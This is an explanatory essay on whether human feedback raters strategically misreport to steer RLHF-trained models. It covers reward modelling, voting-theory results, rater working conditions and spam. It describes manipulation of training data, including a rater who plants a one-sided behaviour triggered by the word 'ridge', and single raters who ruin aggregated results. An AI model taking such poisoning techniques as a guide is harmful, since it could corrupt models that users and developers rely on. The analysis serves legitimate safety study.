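# Whether strategic misreporting by human feedback raters is a realistic threat

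## How human ratings train a model and what misreporting means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A developer starts with a model that has learned to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. This model is fluent but tends to reproduce whatever that writing contained, including abuse and falsehoods. The developer therefore pays people, called raters, to compare or score the model's answers, and adjusts the model so that it gives more answers of the kind they prefer.

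Strategic misreporting happens when a rater gives a judgement she does not hold in order to move the trained model towards what she prefers. Voters do something similar when they abandon a favourite who cannot win. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that existing training methods allow this, and that in the worst case one strategic rater can ruin the result. The proof covers what a rater could gain, but whether paid raters want to change the model, know how to, or would get away with it is an empirical question.

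### From a comparison to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. There were about 33,000 prompts, and for each one a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. Each ranking was then broken into pairs, so four answers gave six pairs and nine gave 36. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons. Contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so even trained raters who were trying to do the job well disagreed on roughly one pair in four.

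To learn from such pairs, a developer needs a link between a choice and a number. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. Suppose every answer has a hidden score, its reward $r$. Then the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), in which people compared short video clips of a program's behaviour, likens the reward gap to the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings. Only the gap counts: adding ten points to every answer to a prompt changes no prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that the formula makes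 no claim that human values really are a single number. It is a workable approximation that lets a developer turn choices into something a computer can optimise.

Nobody can observe $r$, so the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to estimate it. For each recorded comparison, with winner $w$ and loser $l$, training reduces $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$. If the reward model already puts the winner 3 points ahead, this quantity is close to zero and training barely changes the two scores. If it puts the winner 3 points behind, training pushes the scores about twenty times as hard. A rating that contradicts the reward model therefore changes it much more than one that confirms it, though the other comparisons in the data work against that change.

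Suppose ten raters judge the same pair of responses and six choose A. The best-fitting reward gap is $\log(6/4)$, about 0.4. If two of the four dissenters switch to A, the gap becomes $\log(8/2)$, about 1.4, whether they changed their minds, stopped reading or lied. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that standard practice treats conflicting judgements as noisy readings of one shared truth. Where raters really do disagree, fitting a reward model amounts to counting votes, and the developer has chosen an aggregation rule (a procedure that turns many people's judgements into one training target), perhaps without noticing.

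The reward model then stands in for the raters. The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model it started from. The KL term measures how far $\pi$ has drifted from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that drift is penalized. The penalty keeps the language model's output close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

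In the ideal case, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. In the example of the ten raters, with $\beta = 0.5$, training multiplies the odds of A over B by 2.25 if A gets six votes and by 16 if it gets eight. Real training doesn't isolate one pair like this, because it spreads each rating's effect over thousands of prompts, but the direction of the effect is the same. Halpern and colleagues warn that strong optimisation can turn a small error in the rewards into a large shift in what the model says.

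A popular variant drops the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) inverts the solution above. Because the rewards determine the trained model's probabilities, they can be calculated from those probabilities, up to a constant that cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that a developer can apply directly to the language model, raising the probability of the preferred answer and lowering that of the rejected one. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with simpler and more stable training. The method changes little about misreporting, because it uses the same comparisons and formula, and a false rating still affects the language model, only without a reward model in between.

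### Whose judgements enter

Paid raters are the first of three groups, and AI developers still use them. Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Opus 4.8, in a passage that ConductAtlas reproduces, describes workers on data platforms who help with "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing."

Users of a finished product can also rate its responses. Anthropic states that the training mix for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include user data from feedback or bug reports. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions thumbs and feedback buttons as one way such data is collected.

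Members of the public can vote on or write principles for a model's behaviour through consultations called public input processes. Their judgements affect the model less directly than raters' do. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model compares the answers in place of a human. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes Collective Constitutional AI as a process in which an outside body chosen to be representative picks the principles and an AI system applies them. A participant in that process judges a rule that may govern many answers, while a rater judges one pair at a time. Developers also combine human and AI feedback. *Claude Opus 4.5*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic used both for that model. Each rater's choices have less influence when an AI system makes more of the comparisons.

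### Five raters who choose the same answer

A user asks whether her town should allow a wind farm on a nearby ridge. Answer A gives the arguments for and against and leaves the decision to her. Answer B recommends the wind farm and gives three reasons. Five raters are instructed to choose the answer that helps the user more, and all of them choose B.

| What is going on | Why this rater chooses B |
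|---|---|
| Honest disagreement | He thinks a clear recommendation helps more than a list of pros and cons. Most of his colleagues think the opposite. |
| Carelessness | She skims A, misses its second half and clicks. |
| Pay-gaming | He earns a fixed sum per task and always picks the shorter answer, unread, because that is quickest. |
| Strategic misreporting | She thinks A helps the user more, but she wants the finished model to speak up for wind power. |
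| Poisoning | He picks the one-sided answer whenever a prompt contains the word "ridge", so that the finished model will turn one-sided on that cue. |

A developer would see five identical rows in the dataset but would want to handle each one differently. Honest disagreement doesn't need correcting, and filtering it out discards information about what people value. Raters can game their pay without having any view about the model, so proof that they cheat for money is not proof that they try to steer it. A rater can also misreport strategically by exaggerating a real preference, which is milder than reversing a choice. This is possible when a form asks for a degree, as with the 1-to-7 quality scores that InstructGPT's raters also gave.

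In the formal definition of Kleine Buening and colleagues, a truthful rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with her own reward function. A misreporting rater's choices follow the same formula with a different reward function, which she picks for its effect on the final model. Both kinds of rater choose with some randomness. If a truthful rater puts A ahead of B by 1 point, she will still choose B about 27% of the time. Under this definition, only a pattern over many ratings could show that somebody misreported.

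Poisoning differs in its aim. The rater who favours wind power wants a model that suits her better, while a poisoner wants to plant a harmful or false behaviour. Researchers have mostly studied the two separately. According to Kleine Buening and colleagues, research on corrupted ratings assumes that somebody has tampered with a certain fraction of the data and looks for training methods that withstand it, without considering what the attacker hopes to gain. The two can be hard to distinguish in practice, since an enthusiast and a hired lobbyist may supply exactly the same ratings. The distinction still matters for reading the evidence, because experiments in which a few bad ratings spoil a model show how much influence ratings can have, but not whether any rater wants to use it.

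### What the rater's job asks for

All of this assumes that there is a judgement the rater should give. That judgement depends on what the rater's job is, and Coyne (April 2026) distinguishes three ways of understanding the job.

On the first, which he calls extension, raters extend the developer's own views to cases the developer has no time to decide. OpenAI said in *Introducing the Model Spec*, from May 2024, that it intended to use its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, as guidelines for people who work on RLHF, including AI trainers. The principles listed there include assuming an objective point of view and not trying to change anyone's mind. A rater who applies them to the wind farm question should choose A, even if she likes B much better. If she reports her own preference instead, she is being sincere but departing from her instructions.

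On the evidence view, raters supply information the developer lacks, either about a fact (is the claim about turbine noise true?) or about other people's attitudes (would most people find B pushy?). Here too, the rater's own taste doesn't matter, and misreporting means misrepresenting what she believes. On the authority view, raters decide because of who they are, much like members of a small legislature. This is the only view on which raters are always asked for their own preferences, and the only one on which misreporting means exactly what it does in voting theory. Coyne doubts that a lone paid rater ever has such authority. He thinks a group might acquire it if the developer draws its members randomly or representatively from the population and agrees to be bound by their decisions, which sounds more like a public input process than a rating contract.

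The theory therefore doesn't quite describe ordinary paid rating. Kleine Buening and colleagues equate truthful reporting with reporting one's own reward function, and they assume that the raters represent the population the model should serve. Coyne, by contrast, classes InstructGPT as extension. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions, settled hard cases in a shared chat room, and screened applicants partly on agreement with the researchers' own choices, with 75% as a soft threshold. A rater with an agenda in such a job has to present her preference as a reading of the instructions. The developer can also compare her answers with its own, for instance through gold questions (tasks with a known accepted answer, mixed in unannounced).

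The classification is less clear in practice. Ouyang and colleagues say that InstructGPT reflects the contractors' preferences as well as the researchers'. Some of the instructions told raters to make sure that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, and Coyne observes that a rater could judge this by company policy, her own sense of those words or the community's. Anthropic went further with its early assistant of 2022, which Coyne classes as evidence, and mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Where instructions leave such gaps, a rater can favour answers that steer the model towards what she wants without breaking any rule. She may not know that she is doing it, particularly if she had no settled preference between the two answers.

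### What the threat needs

Strategic misreporting can change a model only if four conditions hold together. First, a rater must care more about how the finished model behaves than about doing the job as asked. Second, she must know something about how the developer uses ratings. InstructGPT's contractors both produced training data and evaluated finished models, and a rater who cannot tell which of these she is doing, or whether the task is a test of her own accuracy, will find it hard to target her misreporting. Third, her ratings must still have enough influence after they are pooled with everyone else's. Fourth, the risk of being caught must be low enough, given what she stands to lose.

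The last two conditions are hard to meet together. The ratings that change a reward model most are those that contradict its predictions, and a developer looking for bad raters would naturally check those ratings first.

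## What the models of strategic raters assume and prove

Three people score a chatbot's answer from 0 to 10, and the developer trains on their average. Two of them think the answer deserves a 6 and the third thinks it deserves a 3, so honest scores average 5. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, point out that the third rater can do better by reporting 0, which pulls the average down to 4, closer to her 3. Bringing it to exactly 3 would take a score of −3, which the scale doesn't allow. If the other two respond by each reporting 9, the average rises to the 6 they wanted, and none of the three scores is honest.

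If the developer instead takes the median, the middle score, two honest scores of 6 make the result 6 whatever the third rater reports. When the other two disagree, she can change the median, but not to her advantage. If they report 5 and 8, her honest 3 gives a median of 5. Any other score up to 5 leaves it there, and a score above 5 moves it further from what she wants. The median is therefore strategyproof, meaning that no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. This guarantee holds if each rater only wants the result to be as close as possible to her honest score. It can fail for a rater with some other goal, such as keeping an answer from getting a middling score.

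Few choices about a model's behaviour fit on a single scale, and without one, misreporting is harder to prevent. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if voters may rank the candidates in any order, every voting rule with at least three possible winners either always picks the same voter's favourite or sometimes lets a voter gain by misreporting. The median avoids both problems because a scale rules out most rankings (a rater whose ideal is 3 cannot prefer 9 to 5).

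The theorem proves only that such a set of ballots exists, not how often one comes up, how much the voter gains, or how much she has to know to exploit it. Conitzer and colleagues add that voters may have less reason to manipulate if they don't fully know the rule or each other's preferences. They warn against relying on this, just as engineers don't rely on secrecy to keep a computer safe.

When there are only two candidates, a voter who wants A to win can do no better than vote for A. A rater comparing two answers is in much the same position, as long as her choice affects only those two answers. But training creates the link between comparisons that she would need to gain by lying.

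### Why pooled ratings work like a Borda count

The Borda count is a voting rule that gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count. Their proof assumes unlimited data, uniformly random pairs, and a reward model that can give every answer its own score but has no information about which rater made which choice.

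Conitzer and colleagues compare several voting rules on a set of 23 ballots, and the same ballots show how raters could exploit this one.

| Number of raters | Likes best | Second | Likes least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

If every rater judges all three pairs, there are 69 comparisons, and each answer takes part in 46. With honest ratings, C wins 25 of its comparisons, B wins 24 and A wins 20, so C comes first. If two of the nine raters who like B best falsely choose A over C, C falls to 23 wins and A rises to 22, which puts B first with 24. These two false judgments change the result without involving B, because C's score depends partly on its comparisons with A, which comes last either way.

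The raters succeed only if the right number of them lie. One liar produces only a tie between B and C. If five or more of the nine lie, A overtakes B, and all nine get the answer they like least. A rater who doesn't know how the others have voted, or how many of them are also lying, cannot tell which of these will happen.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use voting theory to explain raters' incentive to misreport, citing Dummett's work on the Borda count, but they did not study raters who lie. Their experiments use synthetic data and a public dataset in which raters judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness.

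### Giving raters a stake in the finished model

Kleine Buening and colleagues explicitly model what motivates each of $k$ raters. A fixed list of features, such as detail or warmth, describes every answer. Each rater gives each feature a weight, and her reward for an answer is the weighted sum of its features. Her utility is the expected reward, under her true weights, of the finished model's answers.

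The developer assigns each rater a set of pairs and estimates her weights from her choices. It then selects the model that gives the raters the highest average utility according to those estimates, with some caution where the estimates are uncertain. A strategic rater can't choose her pairs, but she can answer them as if she had different weights.

The simplest example in the paper has two raters and enough data for the developer to recover their reported weights exactly. Each answer has two features, here called detail and warmth. The first rater cares only about detail, so her weights are (1, 0), and the second cares only about warmth, so his are (0, 1). The model can give either answer *a*, with features (1/2, 1/2), or answer *b*, with features (3/4, 0).

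| | Answer *a* | Answer *b* |
|---|---|---|
| First rater's true utility | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Second rater's true utility | 1/2 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | **1** | 3/4 |
| First rater's utility as reported with weights (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| Total after her misreport | 1/2 | **3/4** |

When the raters report honestly, *a* wins. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth, *b* wins. Her true utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the second rater's falls from 1/2 to 0.

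She lies about a feature she has no opinion on, and the lie is hard to see in her choices. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, she would pick *b* over *a* about 56% of the time if she were truthful, and her false weights raise this only to 68%. The difference is clearer when two answers are equally detailed but one is a full point warmer. If she were truthful, she would choose between them at random, but with the false weights she picks the colder one 73% of the time.

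The example assumes that the second rater reports honestly. If he responded by doubling his reported weight on warmth, *a* would win again, by 1 to 3/4. Kleine Buening and colleagues give a nearly identical example for a maximin rule, which maximises the utility of the worst-off rater.

### How one rater can ruin the result

In that example, the raters lose a quarter of their combined utility. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, under the same training method, a single strategic rater can leave everyone with almost no utility, however many raters there are.

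Their construction uses three features. The strength of each rater's weights is at most $B$, and the size of each answer's features is at most $L$. All the raters but one care only about the first feature, each with a weight of $B/(k-1)$. The remaining rater cares only about the second feature, and nobody cares about the third. Answer *a* has about $L$ of the first feature and nothing else. Answer *b* has none of the first, a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ of the second and about $L$ of the third.

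Honest reports add up to about $BL$ for *a* and almost zero for *b*. The lone rater then reports that she cares only about the third feature, at the full strength $B$. Answer *b* now scores slightly more than *a* and wins. She gains $\varepsilon$, and everyone else gets zero. The proof sums the raters' utilities, while the paper's definitions average them. With averaging, the loss is $BL/k$, which is still nearly all the available utility.

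The lie works only because the other raters care so little. With 40 raters, each of the 39 honest ones reports a preference one thirty-ninth as strong as the limit allows, so the liar matches all of them combined by reporting at the limit. If the honest raters cared a tenth as strongly as the limit allows, their reports for *a* would add up to almost four times hers, and the lie would fail.

The construction also requires the developer to estimate each rater's weights separately. Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's choices into one reward model, and the most a rater can do there is pick *b* every time. With 40 raters and a $BL$ of 5, the honest raters prefer *a* so faintly that each picks it only 53% of the time, while the liar picks *b* more than 99% of the time. When the developer pools these choices, *a* still wins about 52% of the comparisons and ranks first. So the result that makes a single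 rater look most dangerous doesn't apply directly to pooled training, although pooled training has the weakness of the Borda count.

### What it costs to rule misreporting out

A developer might respond by switching to a strategyproof method. But Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further restrictions on what raters may want, every such method will in some cases achieve at most $1/k$ of the best possible average utility, where $k$ is the number of raters. With 40 raters, that is 2.5%.

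The proof treats training as an election. Each candidate becomes an answer with its own feature, so raters can rank the answers in any order. A rater gets a utility of 1 from her favourite, slightly less than 1 from her second choice and almost nothing from the rest. If a training method is strategyproof in this setting, so is the corresponding voting rule. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, that rule must then either follow one fixed rater or have at most two possible winners. For methods that use chance, a later theorem of Gibbard's allows only lotteries over rules of these two kinds.

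Suppose 40 raters each have a different favourite but all share the same second choice. Picking that second choice would give everyone a utility of nearly 1. Following a single rater gives that person a utility of 1 and the other 39 almost nothing, even if a lottery chooses the rater. A rule limited to two answers does no better, because with enough possible compromises there is always one it almost never picks.

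The $1/k$ bound measures how much a method loses by guarding against misreporting, not how much damage misreporting does. The bound gets worse as the number of raters grows, even though each rater has less influence on a simple average.

This bound also describes a worst case, as does the result about the lone liar. The lone liar's success proves that a disastrous combination of preferences exists, and the bound proves that every strategyproof method does badly on some combination. Neither shows how common such combinations are among real raters. If all raters wanted the same thing, for example, letting one of them decide would do no harm. The qualification is easy to miss because, although Kleine Buening and colleagues include "in the worst case" in the abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version, another version of the abstract states the $k$-fold loss without it. An and Du (2026) argue more broadly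 in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that the guarantees in classical results in this field typically cover the worst case and ignore how real data are distributed, and that the methods often depend on people being more rational than they are.

Extra assumptions can soften the bound. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a median-based method that is approximately strategyproof if the model can adjust each feature independently of the others. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) set aside the problem of estimating people's weights and look for strategyproof ways to combine them. One is to hold a separate vote on each question the model will face, counting which answer each person prefers but not how strongly, so that no one gains by exaggerating. Another is to pick one person at random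 and follow her preferences.

They also find that ordinary pooled training amounts to this random choice of person in one limiting case, where raters choose without noise and each has the same share of the ratings on every question. This is compatible with the Borda argument because the two set-ups use the ratings differently. Siththaranjan and colleagues consider a developer who looks for the highest-scoring answer. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' set-up, the finished model gives each answer with some probability. Roughly, if 60% of raters prefer A, the model gives A 60% of the time, and a rater who prefers A adds the most she can to that share by choosing A. Pooled training therefore looks more open to misreporting the harder a developer pushes the model towards the top-scoring answer, which the KL penalty partly controls.

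### Raters who want influence or pay

Hao and Duan (2026) assume a different motive in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, which extends work they first released in 2024. Their raters want the platform to give their reports more weight in future rounds or to pay them more, and Hao and Duan treat the two as equivalent. The raters don't care how the finished model behaves.

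One of their settings is a navigation app whose operator fine-tunes a language model in rounds, for instance once a week. A prompt might ask whether a certain route is congested between 5:20 and 5:40 pm, with one answer being yes and the other no. Each rater, typically a driver, reports how likely she thinks the first answer is to be right. The operator takes a weighted average of these reports and trains the model on the result. It later learns the truth from road sensors and adjusts each rater's weight according to her accuracy.

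A badly chosen formula for the weights rewards exaggeration. Suppose the truth counts as 1 if there was congestion and 0 if there wasn't. A report within 0.2 of the truth gets a weight of 1, a report within 0.5 gets 0.5, and anything further off gets 0. A rater who thinks congestion is 60% likely can expect a weight of 0.3 if she reports 0.6, because she has a 60% chance of getting 0.5. If she reports 0.8, she has a 60% chance of getting 1, so her expected weight doubles to 0.6.

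Hao and Duan's remedy is to shrink each rater's weight in proportion to the squared distance between her report and the truth. For the same rater, the expected squared distance is 0.24 if she reports 0.6, 0.28 if she reports 0.8 and 0.40 if she reports 1, so she expects to lose the least weight by reporting honestly. They prove that this holds whatever she believes, and that over many rounds the platform does nearly as well, on average, as if it had relied on its most accurate rater from the start. A median doesn't achieve this, since it never gives the most accurate rater full weight. The method also tolerates some faulty sensors. If the check is wrong with probability at most 5%, a rater's best report differs from her true belief by at most 0.05.

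Hao and Duan's mechanism depends on having a truth to check ratings against. They acknowledge that ordinary crowdsourcing tasks, such as those on Amazon Mechanical Turk, don't offer this kind of verification. No later event will show whether a rater was right to prefer a balanced answer about a wind farm to a one-sided one. The mechanism therefore suits ratings of fact better than ratings of taste, and the behaviour it prevents is closer to gaming the payment scheme than to steering a model.

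### The field evidence and the assumptions to test

Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that their assumption is more realistic than the one in Hao and Duan's earlier paper, because people care about what the model ends up doing. Neither paper tests this claim on raters. To support the idea that people may have reasons to manipulate their feedback, Kleine Buening and colleagues cite a survey of RLHF's open problems and two studies of the political leanings and opinions that language models express. Such leanings are poor evidence that raters lie, because a model can also pick them up from honest raters or from the text it first learned from.

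Hao and Duan come closer to field evidence. They cite the "wet bias" of weather forecasters who deliberately overstate the chance of rain, which they say forecasters do to gain influence over a platform's combined forecast. Their source is a 2017 theory paper by Roughgarden and Schrijvers, not forecasting records. They also cite studies of crowd workers who lied about themselves to qualify for better-paid tasks. These cases make it plausible that people distort their reports when it benefits them, but neither involves rating a language model's answers. In their own experiments, Hao and Duan fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using simulated raters and recorded radio signals.

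None of these papers cites a case in which a rater steered a language model by misreporting. This is only weak evidence against the threat, because none of them involved a search for one.

In Kleine Buening and colleagues' model, raters are truthful when they report their own preferences. Even a perfectly strategyproof method would therefore not stop the rater who misreports to make the language model favor wind power. It would encourage her to pick the one-sided answer, although her instructions asked for the more helpful one.

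For a rater to profit in the way the worked examples describe, several things have to be true of her and of her job.

| Assumption | How it enters the models | What to find out about real raters |
|---|---|---|
| Raters care about the final model | Kleine Buening and colleagues define utility by the answers the finished model gives. Hao and Duan define it by influence or pay. | Whether a rater has any stake in the model once the job is over |
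| Raters know the rule | To find her lie, the first of the two raters must know the second's weights, the features of both answers and how the developer combines reports. | What developers tell raters, and what raters can work out for themselves |
| Raters are few | Reporting 0 instead of 3 moves an average of three scores by a full point, but an average of 40 scores by less than a tenth of a point. | How many people rate, and how many of them judge similar prompts |
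| The developer identifies raters individually | A separate estimate for each rater lets one full-strength report match 39 faint ones. Pooling limits her to her share of the comparisons. | Whether the developer estimates each rater's preferences or pools all the choices |
| Misreporting carries no penalty | Utility in Kleine Buening and colleagues' model includes no lost pay or lost work. The first of the two raters gains only 1/4, so a larger expected penalty would deter her. | How often developers check ratings, and what a rater loses if they catch her |

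## What paid raters gain and lose by the answers they give

Most people who rate answers for a large AI company work through an outside vendor. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a study for the research group SOMO, Silva counts at least 30 firms that supply human data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Some, such as Appen and TELUS Digital, hire workers and sell their labour to clients. Others, such as Scale AI and Mercor, run online platforms that give tasks to large pools of contractors. A rater's pay and chance of further work therefore usually depend on a vendor, which has to keep its client satisfied.

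### Pay, time limits and checks

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* describes these jobs in the United States in detail. For the report, AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They recruited respondents through union members, social media and worker networks, which probably drew in people with grievances. Some respondents moderate content or rate search results instead of chatbot answers. The percentages are therefore only a rough guide to raters in general.

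Respondents' median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $435 a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said that their employer paid for waiting time. Specialists can earn far more. Mercor pays around 30,000 people by the hour, including lawyers, doctors and cooks, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Fortune (2026) describes Mercor openings for investment banking analysts, linguists and sports journalists. Four of Uber's AI-training contractors said that it paid more per hour than their earlier jobs of this kind, but the Business Insider report, excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, also describes chaotic scheduling and a lack of training.

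Time is short in many of these jobs. Of the 69% of survey respondents whose employer sets an average time for each task, more than half thought it was often too short to do the task accurately. A Telus worker described having five minutes to check a YouTube video that might run for three hours, with no pay for any extra minutes. A former worker on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, said that tasks that run past their time limit expire and pay nothing. Fortune (2023) reported a similar complaint from raters working on Google's Bard chatbot, who said that an automated system flagged them for taking too long, which Google disputed. OnLabor (2023) quotes guidelines from the same period that told raters to rely on their current knowledge or a quick web search.

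Vendors also check the quality of the work, because if only speed counted, raters would earn the most by clicking at random. One Telus worker said that his employer scored workers every week on quality-control tasks, which serve the same purpose as gold questions. A worker in Texas for GlobalLogic, which supplies raters to Google, had to reach 97% accuracy against written guidelines that didn't cover many of the answers that came up. Other people also review the ratings. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business recalled being marked down by a reviewer who had none, and said that when raters appealed, managers advised them to raise their average by doing more good tasks.

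A bad score can cost a rater her income. In the survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended (though the text says "nearly a quarter"), and 88% of those were not paid during the suspension. One Outlier worker lost access for three months, apparently because of an automated flag. At the survey's median pay and hours, that would cost about $5,700. Silva adds that on platforms that pay by the task, the client pays only if it approves the result.

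Raters often have to guess what will count against them. Only 14% of respondents thought their employer made the standards for staying in good standing completely clear. Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, said platforms reveal little about suspensions to keep scammers from learning how to avoid them. That vagueness would also hinder a rater who wanted to misreport without losing her job.

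She may not know whose model she is training, either. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* reports that Outlier does not reveal its clients, and also documents a black market in rater accounts. But many of the workers AWU-CWA and TechEquity interviewed knew they were working on Google products. And according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, Business Insider found that Scale AI kept instructions for Google, Meta and xAI projects in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. A rater on one of those projects could have learned who the client was and what it wanted.

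### When the majority's answer pays better

Gold questions work when there is an accepted answer. Where there isn't one, a vendor has to compare a rater with a reviewer or with other raters. *Minority Reports* (2025) cites an earlier method that identifies "adversarial" workers by their repeated disagreements and filters them out once the tasks are complete. A rater who expects a check like this has a reason to predict the usual answer and give that instead of her own.

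Suppose a vendor pays a rater a 20-cent bonus each time her choice matches a colleague's. She has 100 comparisons, each between a blunt answer and a gentle one. She prefers the blunt answer, as do 30% of the raters in the pool.

| | She reports her own view | She reports the majority's view |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of matching one colleague picked at random | 30% | 70% |
| Expected bonus over 100 comparisons | $6 | $14 |
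| Chance of matching the majority among five colleagues | 16% | 84% |
| Expected bonus over 100 comparisons | about $3 | about $17 |

A rater with a minority view stands to lose more by answering honestly if her answer is compared with the majority vote of five people instead of with one colleague's answer, even though the larger group seems fairer. One colleague might share her view, but a majority vote among five usually hides the people who do.

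The bonus may matter less than keeping the job. Suppose only 20 of the 100 comparisons involve bluntness, and she matches a colleague on 80% of the other 80. If she is honest, she can expect to match on 70 comparisons. If she hides her taste for bluntness, she can expect to match on 78. A project that drops raters who match less than 75% of the time would keep her only if she hid it.

To misreport in order to match the majority, a rater needs to know what the majority thinks. If she has no other information, her own preference is some evidence of other people's, so answering honestly may be her best way to match them. She can learn from written guidelines, rejected tasks and reviewers' comments that a different answer is more likely to match. Because so many workers find the standards unclear, those who conform are probably aiming at what they imagine a reviewer wants, which may not be the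 majority view.

If half of the minority conforms, a 70-30 split in favour of the gentle answer becomes 85-15 in the data. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the best-fitting reward gap grows from about 0.8 to 1.7. In the ideal case with $\beta = 0.5$, training then multiplies the odds of the gentle answer by 32 instead of 5.4. The raters who conformed misreported on purpose and changed the model a good deal, but they moved it away from what they like. They kept their own view out of the data to protect their pay, whereas a strategic misreporter would risk her pay to exaggerate hers. Conforming also raises agreement among the raters, which may please the developer.

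How often this happens is unclear, but the incentive exists in some projects. The former Outlier worker described these projects as "subjective but they like to say it is objective". In such projects, a rater with an unusual but sincere judgement looks like one who made a mistake.

### Lying to get work and to get through it

Better-documented forms of dishonesty involve money, and some begin before the first rating. In studies that Hao and Duan cite, some Mechanical Turk workers lied about their demographic traits, past experience or devices to qualify for better-paid tasks. Even a low rate of lying can fill a specialised project with impostors. If 20 people in a pool of 1,000 meet a requirement, and 5% of the other 980 falsely claim to, 49 of the 69 people who claim to qualify are lying. The share of impostors grows as the qualification gets rarer, so projects that want experts are particularly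 at risk.

Scale AI's work for Google seems to have had this problem. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* relays an Inc. magazine investigation that drew on internal Scale documents and former contractors. A programme called Bulba Experts was meant to provide Google with contributors who had relevant expertise. According to those documents, contributors flooded it with spam between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT-style models. A former manager of a task queue said that nobody verified the degrees clients asked for, and that Scale's allocation staff once put 800 spammers into the manager's team. Many spammers still got paid. Some whom Scale removed came back by using a VPN, which disguises a user's location.

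A Scale spokesperson told Inc. that the story contained many inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers." The two accounts are partly compatible, since contributors could have submitted a great deal of spam and Scale could have filtered out most of it. But the former manager also said that there were too few people to track down the spammers, and Landymore gives no figure for how much spam reached Google. The case is good evidence that contractors cheated a vendor on a large scale but much weaker evidence that they damaged a model, and nothing in it suggests that any of them wanted to.

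Chatbots make this kind of cheating easier. Supervisors at Scale were advised to screen entries with ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect text written by ChatGPT. But Andrew Lauzon, a senior rater at GlobalLogic, said in an interview quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity that raters there who didn't know something were told to ask Gemini, Google's own model, and move on. Neither account gives the number of ratings that came from a chatbot, so they establish only that some did.

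Raters who copy a chatbot's judgement can harm the trained model more than raters who answer at random. Suppose people divide evenly between two answers and a fifth of raters stop reading them. If those raters click at random, the result stays close to 50-50. If they all ask the same chatbot and get the same choice, the result becomes 60-40. The model then learns to favour the chatbot's choice, even though the raters only wanted to finish early.

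### Modelling the rater who saves effort

Two 2025 papers by overlapping teams treat this rater as the main problem. Both use a principal-agent model, which economists apply when one party (the principal, here the developer) pays another (the agent, here the rater) for effort it cannot observe. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) expect tired or unmonitored raters to save effort by answering at random, and do not assume that they have bad intentions.

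In their model, a rater treats some share of her tasks carefully, and on those she picks each answer with the true probability that people prefer it to the other. On the rest, she picks either answer with equal probability. She chooses the share that best balances expected pay against effort. Her utility does not depend on how the finished AI model behaves.

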